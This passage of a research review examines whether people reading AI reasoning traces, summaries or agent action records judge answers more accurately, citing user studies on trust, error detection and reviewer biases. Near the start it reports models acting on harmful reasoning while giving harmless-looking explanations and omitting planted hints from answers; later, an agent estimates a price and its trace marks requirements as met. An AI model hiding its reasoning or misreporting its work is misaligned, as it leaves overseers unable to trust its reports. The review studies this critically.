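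According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in traces build on one another, models don't use most of the errors in their traces to derive the final answer. Language models did the mapping, but the result held when a different model did it. A reviewer who finds a wrong step therefore has reason to check the answer, but it may still be correct.

### Easier to read, further from the answer

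The texts people find easiest to follow may be the least connected to the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of text that accompanied answers to questions about a passage. Each person saw five examples of one kind: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations that an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts.

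Readers found the raw traces hardest to follow, rating them 3.46 out of 5 on whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the assembled derivations. They also found the raw traces much more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65 versus 2.87).

These are ratings, and nobody tested whether the readers had understood correctly. Readers also agreed strongly that the summaries and assembled derivations helped them see why the model had reached its conclusion. But a different model, GPT-4o-mini, had written the summaries, and the derivations weren't a record of any model's reasoning. Readers can evidently feel that they understand a model's reasons from a text that had no effect on its answer.

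A summary can also omit the evidence a reviewer most needs. Young's study compared traces with the answers users see, though it didn't cover summaries. A keyword search found mentions of the planted hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model in the addition experiment, the figures were 93% and 0%. Asking the model to explain itself may not recover the missing evidence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on harmful reasoning while giving explanations that look harmless.

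A summary has a more basic problem for someone who wants to intervene, because editing it doesn't edit the trace. If the woman changes "Comparing departure times" to "Comparing Saturday departure times", the trace still contains the weekday trains. Her correction can affect the recommendation only if the product passes it back to the model as a message.

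## Does reading the reasoning help people decide whether to accept an answer?

Most people who see an AI's reasoning read some of it and then decide whether to accept the answer, without editing the reasoning. The reasoning helps them decide only if it makes right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. If it makes every answer more convincing, they will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

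Researchers can separate these effects by measuring how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose that without reasoning, people accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If reading the reasoning raises those figures to 75% and 65%, people have become easier to convince but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap is still ten points. If only the first figure rises, they have become better at distinguishing them. Average accuracy can hide this difference, because people who accept every answer score well when the AI is usually right.

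### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both rates using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument but could rarely check the answer themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

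| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Everyone saw as many wrong answers as right ones, so the two acceptance rates determine false trust. For the full trace, it is 54.0 / (54.0 + 75.0), or 41.9%.

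Palod and colleagues' results are more favourable to reasoning traces than their conclusion, which is that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw none, and no more wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that had nothing to read. On problems that people said they could not solve, those with a trace judged 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those without. Even so, people who saw a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

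The groups were small, and each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements. People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers (46.9% against 54.2%), but chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly a third of the time. The rise of almost 15 points in accepted right answers is harder to explain by chance.

Only the one-sided explanation was associated with higher acceptance of wrong answers, and the rise was less than four points. Khanna, Wang and colleagues found this pattern more clearly in a larger experiment, reported in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT, and then revised their figures. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a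 short reason for it, such as the patient's symptoms and test results. These reasons were explanations attached to the advice, not reasoning traces.

Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a student gave to the correct diagnosis. According to their abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. In their detailed results, the gain was about 6 points and the loss was between 4 and 5.

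Explanations mattered most when the advice contradicted the student's first opinion. When students started with the wrong diagnosis and the AI was right, they put 74.6% on the correct diagnosis after a recommendation alone and 88.4% after one with an explanation. When students started with the right diagnosis and the AI was wrong, even a recommendation alone lowered what they put on the correct diagnosis from an average of 79.9% to 35.7%. A recommendation with an explanation lowered it to 21.3%.

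Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how far the students should have moved. If a student gives a diagnosis the probability *p*, and an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it, the new probability should be

*p* × 0.73 / (*p* × 0.73 + (1 − *p*) × 0.27/4).

The 0.27 is the AI's error rate, which the formula divides equally among the other four diagnoses. A student who thought the recommended diagnosis was 5% likely should raise that to 36%. Khanna and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to find how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the changes students made. When the advice was right, the implied accuracy was 83.9% without an explanation and 88.2% with one. A student who started at 5% would then go to 52% without an explanation or 61% with one. When the advice was wrong, the implied accuracies were 75.8% and 79.2%. So students overrated the AI even without explanations,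 and explanations added another three or four points.

Explanations still improved accuracy by 3.2 points on average because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations like these would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 42% of the time, or 52% using the figures in the abstract. But the average gives gains and losses equal weight, so it may understate the harm done when a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis.

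### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Accepting more answers is reasonable for someone who has no better information than the AI, but riskier for someone with private knowledge, such as a woman who knows that her grandmother can't manage the stairs. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation experimentally in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

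The study's 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience, along with ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate. Participants knew that the AI never had this rating.

The missing rating, personality fit, mattered more than education or experience. The formula that determined who was hired gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and fit 1.5, so each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of being hired by about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education and 3.3 for experience. Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that people would be less accurate than the AI when they lacked the fit rating and more accurate when they had it.

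Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final prediction. They earned money for each correct prediction. One group saw no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw an extensive version with three such lines. Both versions were streamlined rewrites of the original reasoning trace from Google's Gemini model.

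| Reasoning on display | Agreement with the AI, without private knowledge | Agreement with the AI, with private knowledge | Accuracy gained from private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Once they had the extra rating, all three groups agreed with the AI less often and made much more accurate predictions. But among people who saw reasoning, agreement with the AI fell less, and accuracy rose by two to three percentage points less, or about one fewer correct prediction in every 30 to 50. Chen and colleagues describe this as reasoning "crowding out" private knowledge.

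The last column of the table shows a difference between two phases, so a group can gain less either because it did worse with the extra rating or because it did better without it. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning brought modest improvements when people and the AI had the same information, so part of the smaller gain may come from doing better without the rating. The agreement figures are stronger evidence. Reasoning raised agreement by no more than two points when people had little reason to disagree with the AI, and by about four points when they had a good reason. Agreement in the first phase was already close to 90% and had less room to rise, which may explain some of that difference.

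The design rules out two simple explanations. People weren't using the AI to avoid thinking about the candidate, because they had already committed to a prediction. They also weren't assuming that the AI had taken personality fit into account.

These participants had live read-only visibility of the AI's reasoning. The text appeared word by word at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read, so many of them probably read it after it had finished. They could not interrupt to add information, such as that the candidate had been rude in the interview, and could use such information only by overruling the AI at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest testing an interface that lets users interrupt with this kind of information.

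### Overestimating one's own score

People who follow an AI too readily could limit the damage if they knew how much to doubt the answers. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces help people judge this. They asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, using an AI chat. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask further questions, but could not alter its reasoning.

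Fernandes and colleagues compared three groups of people, using problems on which the AI got five out of ten right. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second saw the answer together with a short summary of the reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers expected either form of reasoning to help people do better.

In the experiment, reading the AI's reasoning didn't help people decide whether to accept its answers. People who saw only the answers solved an average of 6.18 problems, compared with 6.11 for those who also saw summaries of the reasoning and 5.46 for those who saw the full reasoning. All three groups did better than the AI alone, but no group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show complementarity, which means that people and AI together do better than either alone.

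Afterwards, people estimated how many problems they had solved. The averages were all close to eight, at 7.92 with answers only, 8.07 with summaries and 7.91 with full traces. People with full traces overestimated their scores the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for those who saw only answers, because they solved fewer problems than the other groups but gave similar estimates.

Confidence in individual answers was not much more informative. On a scale of 0 to 100, people were about five or six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap was similar in all three groups. People who said they kept a careful check on their own thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

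It is hard to say what lowered the full-trace group's scores, because the trace was not the only difference between the groups. GPT-5 provides summaries but not its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B for that group and GPT-5 for the other two. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but they may have written differently and made different kinds of mistake. The button was another difference, and Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to settle on an answer before seeing the AI's. That is plausible, but they didn't test the button separately, and it may have left some people working from a long trace without a clear conclusion.

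The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. Their scores were almost identical, but trust in the AI was 3.83 out of 5 with summaries and 3.61 with answers alone. People who saw summaries also had to rate the reasoning after each problem, so the groups weren't perfectly matched. Still, the result suggests that a summary can make people trust an AI more without making them more accurate.

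In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Someone who copied every answer would have scored five, so this difference may account for some of the lower scores. Only a minority in each group, 20.8% with the full trace and 28.6% with the summary, said they worked out an answer themselves and compared it with the AI's, which is presumably how the designers hoped people would use the reasoning. One person in the summary group wrote that "if I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer".

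### What makes the reasoning convincing?

Chen and colleagues found that showing some reasoning affected people, but agreement did not differ between one line of reasoning and three. If length were the cause, three lines should have produced more agreement, because research on persuasion has found that people who aren't examining an argument closely may treat its length as a sign of its strength. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the content mattered, for example by showing reasoning unrelated to the candidate. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations with no useful information could still influence trust.

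Fernandes and colleagues favour an explanation based on *processing fluency*, or how easily people take something in. An orderly argument is easy to follow, and readers may mistake that ease for understanding the problem. One participant wrote that the AI "guided me step by step" and made them more confident of picking the right answer.

Fernandes and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of traces on overestimation passed through how interesting and exciting people found the AI. Both trace groups rated it 0.45 standard deviations higher than the answer-only group did. Each additional standard deviation in this rating was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.07 standard deviations, or a seventh of a problem. Full traces increased overestimation by 0.70 of a problem, so this path accounts for about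 a fifth of the increase. Trust made no clear contribution once the analysis included this rating.

This is weak support for the fluency account. Nobody varied how easy the text was to read, and finding an AI exciting is not the same as finding its reasoning easy to follow. The link could also run the other way, since people who think they did well may view the AI more favourably afterwards. If fluent reasoning inflated people's sense of their own understanding, the trace groups should also have given higher estimates of their scores, but their estimates were not reliably higher. Full traces are also an odd example of fluent text. Readers in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment found them the hardest of four formats to follow, and about a tenth of the full-trace group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment complained that they were too long or confusing.

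Palod and colleagues also found that people accepted more answers, but judged them less accurately, when they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said the trace hadn't helped. But people gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

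The evidence on confident wording is better, because researchers have varied it directly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one piece of AI reasoning each, about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers assigned each piece a hedged, neutral or confident style by changing words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". People said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

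With hedged wording, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Confident wording seems to make people less critical of the reasoning without making the verdict more persuasive. However, the averages appear to include both sound and flawed reasoning, so some of the drop may come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

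In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that explicit statements of confidence had a broader effect. They showed 68 people an AI's answers to six factual questions, with reasoning that sometimes ended in a sentence about how certain the AI was. People accepted 96% of answers when this sentence expressed certainty, 91% when it was absent and 84% when it expressed doubt. Their trust in the AI was also highest with the expression of certainty and lowest with the expression of doubt. The effect may have been broader than in Park and colleagues' study because a separate sentence about certainty is hard to miss. It may also have been broader because each participant saw all three versions and could compare them, whereas Park and colleagues showed each participant only one.

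Higher acceptance was not necessarily overreliance here, because the answers may have been correct. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast. If its other answers were also correct, expressions of doubt led people to reject more right answers. An AI can also cause mistakes by sounding unsure when it is right.

The medical students' results suggest that an explanation can reduce the benefit of expressing uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities still assigned 18.2% to the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, the figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a coherent explanation makes an uncertain recommendation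 seem more definite, though they did not test this separately.

Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only if the person clicked to open it. The timing made no significant difference to trust or acceptance, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. All three groups could only read the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of giving people more control over it.

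### Using visible faults

People respond to bad reasoning when they can see what is wrong with it. Park and colleagues took sound reasoning and introduced one kind of error at a time. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69.0% of people reported an error, and when it included an invented detail, 66.3% did, compared with 15.5% for the sound versions. Seeing the reasoning thus gave many people a reason for doubt that the verdict alone would not have.

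People who reported an error in flawed reasoning also trusted the system less than those who missed it, rating it 1.99 out of 7 on average compared with 3.12. It isn't clear whether the distrust came before or after they noticed the error. People who dislike a verdict may look harder for errors in the reasoning, and agreement with the verdict was closely tied to trust throughout the experiment. This is especially likely with the moral questions, since most people have an opinion about the behaviour in the picture before they read any reasoning.

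A visible fault in the reasoning can also mislead people. In Sun and colleagues' study, participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. In the Miami example, the flawed version places the city in California but still reaches the right answer, so rejecting the answer because of that step would be an understandable mistake.

Missing steps are much harder to spot. When Park and colleagues removed an important premise or inference, only 39.4% of people noticed, and agreement with the verdict stayed close to the level for sound reasoning. Some people may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. But omissions were the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning that six models produced without deliberate errors, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases.

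Private knowledge is missing from a trace in much the same way. If the assistant doesn't know about the grandmother, every line of its train comparison can be accurate without mentioning stairs. The woman has to notice the omission and give it enough weight to reject an argument that otherwise looks complete. Participants in the hiring experiment didn't have to notice the gap, because Chen and colleagues had told them exactly what the AI lacked, but they still agreed with the AI more often when they could read its reasoning.

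## Can a reviewer find the error in a finished record?

People who guess whether to accept an answer will be right about half the time, but they are much less likely to guess which step is faulty. Some researchers therefore plant an error in a piece of reasoning, or pick an answer they know is wrong, and see whether people find the fault.

A reviewer may notice that something is wrong (*detection*) and may also identify the faulty step (*location*). A reviewer who rejects sound reasoning raises a *false alarm*. A high detection rate alone is weak evidence of skill, because a reviewer who rejects everything will detect every error.

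### Planted errors in school arithmetic

One school problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A correct solution converts the sides to 5 and 10 feet and multiplies them to get 50. If a solution converted the 60-inch width to 6 feet, a careful reader could find the mistake using only the question and some arithmetic.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to problems of this kind. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

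Each student saw the reasoning as plain text, as text shown one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a graph of quantities joined by operations. Students with the last three formats could move back and forth through the steps, but no student could change the reasoning, so they all had retrospective visibility.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
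|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nearly all the solutions were wrong. A student who called every one incorrect would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average for any display. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

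The location figures are better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess at the faulty one would have been right between a seventh and a quarter of the time. Students located errors much more often than that with every display, and did better with the three interactive displays than with plain text. The differences among those three were small enough to be due to chance, as were the differences in time between each of them and plain text. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the separate comparisons between displays are more reliable.

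It isn't clear which feature helped. Besides buttons, the interactive displays had a summary of the facts in the question and matching colours to show where each quantity appeared. Students who read plain text had neither. A static page with the summary and colours might have worked just as well.

### Why the best display differs between experiments

Plain text did best in another experiment. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats. In one, it wrote ordinary step-by-step text. In others, it made a plan and then carried it out, or split the problem into smaller ones and solved them in order. Fifty people checked the answers for errors, which had been planted in only some of them.

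People located 95.5% of the errors with step-by-step text, but only 57.1% with the plan-first format. They raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound answers with step-by-step text and 19.2% with the plan-first format. More people chose the plan-first format as their overall favourite (26%) than any other.

People most often chose the format with smaller problems as the best for locating errors, and they weren't far wrong, since they located 90.5% of the errors with it. Lim and colleagues count this preference as mistaken because the format also had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8%. But each person judged only one answer per format in this part of the study, so the difference in false alarms between this format and step-by-step text amounts to about three judgements. The difference in how often people located errors with step-by-step text and with the plan-first format is harder to explain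 by chance.

These results contradict Zhou and colleagues' less directly than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model write different reasoning for each format. A plan adds text that a reviewer has to read and compare with the steps that follow, which may distract from a faulty calculation. The answers also averaged only about four steps, so readers needed little help navigating them.

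Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, tested graphs on two kinds of problem. Some of their 204 participants solved word puzzles, such as working out when somebody could have gone to the park. Others solved picture puzzles where they continued a pattern of shapes. Everyone answered, read an AI's reasoning, then answered again. In five of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

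Half the design compared text with a graph of the same information, in which lines showed which statements supported or opposed others. In the word puzzles, people with graphs followed the AI to a wrong answer 14 percentage points less often than people with text, and 20 points less often when the puzzles were hard. In the picture puzzles, graphs made people's decisions worse. When the AI was wrong, people with graphs reached the right answer 23 points less often, and when it was right, they rejected its answer 19 points more often.

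Wang and colleagues call this a change in trust calibration, although they measured appropriate reliance. Their explanation is that a graph of statements suits a verbal argument, because each link is an inference the reader can check. In a picture puzzle, the reader has to translate the statements back into shapes while keeping the pictures in mind. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures themselves, which would have made this easier.

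People rated graphs as less satisfying than text for word puzzles, where graphs helped, and more satisfying for picture puzzles, where graphs did harm. A developer who chose between the displays by user preference would therefore have chosen the worse one for both kinds of puzzle.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested reasoning written specifically for people to check. Each step included its goal, assumptions and result, so a reader could check it without remembering the rest. Clicking a step showed which earlier steps it relied on. Eighty people checked four solutions to school arithmetic problems, two right and two wrong, in either this format or ordinary step-by-step text.

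Readers rated the new format as more useful and easier to use, but they didn't judge the solutions more accurately. They judged 62% of solutions correctly with the new format and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new format was about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out its benefits. Readers could also send the model a correction at the step where they saw a mistake, but these scores are for their first judgement, before any correction.

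The four experiments asked reviewers to do different things:

| Task | Faults | Length of the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, 125 people | One planted error in nine of ten solutions | Four to seven steps | Interactive displays beat plain text |
| Arithmetic, facts and logic, 50 people | One planted error in some answers | About four steps | Step-by-step text did best |
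| Word and picture puzzles, 204 people | An argument for a wrong answer in five of 15 puzzles | Short enough to draw as a graph | Graphs helped with words and did harm with pictures |
| School arithmetic, 80 people | The model's own mistakes in two of four solutions | About 345 or 1,090 tokens (pieces of words) | The longer, self-contained format made no clear difference |

The type of error may explain why people did much worse in Schröppel's experiment than in Zhou and colleagues', though both used problems from the same collection. Zhou and colleagues planted errors, each a single bad step in an otherwise sound solution. Schröppel used the model's own mistakes, and since the model got only about one problem in 20 wrong, those problems were probably unusually tricky. A model that misreads a question may also reason consistently from its misreading, so that no single step looks out of place.

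All four experiments used short reasoning that contained most of what a reader needed to check it. An agent's record can include dozens of actions and web pages, and the evidence of a mistake may be on a page the agent never opened.

### Reviewing what an agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft with an agent that browses the web. The agent leaves an action trace with a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

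In the first study, people used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. People complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

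These participants could intervene while the agent worked. In the other two studies, participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether the answer was right. The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, shown with the agent's assumptions.

When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest to review. People saw each type of summary with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

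When people explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". In the wedding example, a flowchart might show the assistant opening a timetable, comparing two connections and choosing the 11:05. That is a sensible way to choose a train, but the flowchart would look the same whether the timetable was for a weekday or a Saturday.

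For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight answers, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

People judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new design and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that the new design did not help people find errors, since they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. The improvement came from two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

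When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace, but the study was so small that the true difference could be zero. When they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. That difference is also uncertain, but it is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

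The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account of what it had done. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. A display built from the trace can make the trace's claims easier to find, but it can also make any errors in them more convincing.

Reviewers also had trouble judging what was missing. All 12 people in the third study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had no way to check whether the search was complete. Highlighting more of the trace wouldn't solve this, because the trace doesn't include the contents of pages the agent didn't open.

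### Checks that would have passed anyway

A reviewer can also test the result instead of reading about how the agent produced it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this with code. Thirty-six people each did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code and put it directly into their file. They could then read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or ask the agent about it.

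In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than run the automatic checks, but what they did often couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to write code to add up a club member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

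Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each defect. The 43 failures divide up as follows:

- In six cases, people relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code.
- In five, they tested a specific requirement, but not the one that the code broke.
- In five, their test exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise it.
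- In four, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Generic checks therefore account for just over half the failures. In the five cases where people saw the evidence, they misread it, so even with a well-chosen test, someone has to know what the result should be. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people.

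People improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They recognised the defects more often and their checks seemed better aimed, though they were no more likely to make extra checks. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the effect is not established and needs further research.

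### Judging when the outcome is known

People in these experiments began without knowing whether the answer was right. Outside the laboratory, people often review a record because something has gone wrong. Knowing this helps them search, because they don't have to work out whether there is a mistake before looking for it. But psychologists have found two ways in which knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of what led to it.

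*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some people read only the description. He told others that one of the four outcomes had occurred, but varied which one, so many of them received false information.

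Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People gave a higher probability to the outcome they believed had occurred, whether or not it really had, and that belief also affected which details of the description they saw as relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still gave it too high a probability. In a third, people overestimated how well others who did not know the outcome would have predicted it.

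Something similar may happen to someone who reviews the wedding assistant's trace after the woman has missed the ceremony. Once they know that the 11:05 doesn't run on Saturdays, the word "weekday" at the top of the timetable seems impossible to overlook. They have found the real error but misjudged how easy it was to find, so they may conclude that the woman should have seen it while the assistant was working and that a warning would have been unnecessary.

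*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it couldn't have known the outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants read either that the operation succeeded or that the man died, then rated the decision.

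Baron and Hershey's participants rated a doctor's decision more highly when the outcome was good, even though the doctor had the same information in either case. The pattern held across five studies of medical decisions and gambles with money. When asked, participants generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings showed the effect.

Outcome bias could lead reviewers to approve bad AI reasoning. Suppose the Saturday and weekday timetables happen to be the same, so the woman catches the 11:05 and arrives in time. A reviewer who knows she arrived in time may rate the assistant's reasoning as sound, even though the assistant consulted the wrong timetable. The same mistake could make the next user late.

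It is sometimes reasonable to consider the outcome, however. Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but someone reading an AI's trace doesn't know whether it includes everything that shaped the answer. A bad outcome is therefore some evidence of a fault that the trace doesn't reveal, and a reviewer is right to become more suspicious.

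None of the experiments on AI reasoning described above tested for hindsight bias or outcome bias. Researchers could give everyone the same trace but tell one group that the answer had proved right, another that it had proved wrong, and a third nothing. Hindsight bias would show up in people's estimates of how many first-time readers would spot the error, and outcome bias in their ratings of the reasoning. Until someone runs such a test, the case for expecting these biases in AI review rests on studies of how people judge wars, operations and gambles. A reviewer could guard against both with little effort by rating the reasoning before learning the outcome.

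### What a finished record makes possible

Someone reviewing a finished run can see all of it. A step that looks harmless at first may matter later, as when an agent estimates a ticket price and then uses it in every calculation that follows. A person watching live has to remember the estimate or notice its importance at once, while a reviewer can work backwards from the final figure and check whether the ticket price came from a page the agent read.

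The reviewer can also set the pace. Participants in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment saw reasoning appear at 20 words a second, but someone reading a record can stop at a difficult step and check it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on fixing the code rather than checking it. But people also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, 62% compared with 43%, which would fit with stopping to read and think.

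People may not check a record even when they have time to. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study redid the agent's task themselves in a browser. Some said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. If a thorough review takes as long as doing the task, there may be no point in using the agent.

Testing the finished result can be quicker than reading the reasoning, and it works whether or not the trace is faithful. If a charge and an equal refund don't add up to zero, the code is wrong, however good the explanation. Such tests are often impossible halfway through a run, because there is no finished code to run or chosen train to look up. A reviewer who finds a fault in the finished result may be able to fork the run from an earlier step instead of starting again.

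The woman in the wedding example could look up the 11:05 in the Saturday timetable before she leaves. That would take a minute and reveal the mistake without her reading any of the trace. A generic check of whether the assistant had added up the journey times correctly would miss it. She could also find out whether the station where they change trains has a lift. This matters only because her grandmother is coming, and nobody could find the answer in the assistant's record.

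## What happens when users can edit the reasoning before the answer?

Users who can edit an AI's reasoning before it answers can add facts it lacks, such as the grandmother in the wedding example, in time to affect the answer. Several research groups have built systems that allow this. Most of these groups asked users how the experience felt, and fewer measured whether their answers or decisions improved.

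### How Hippo works

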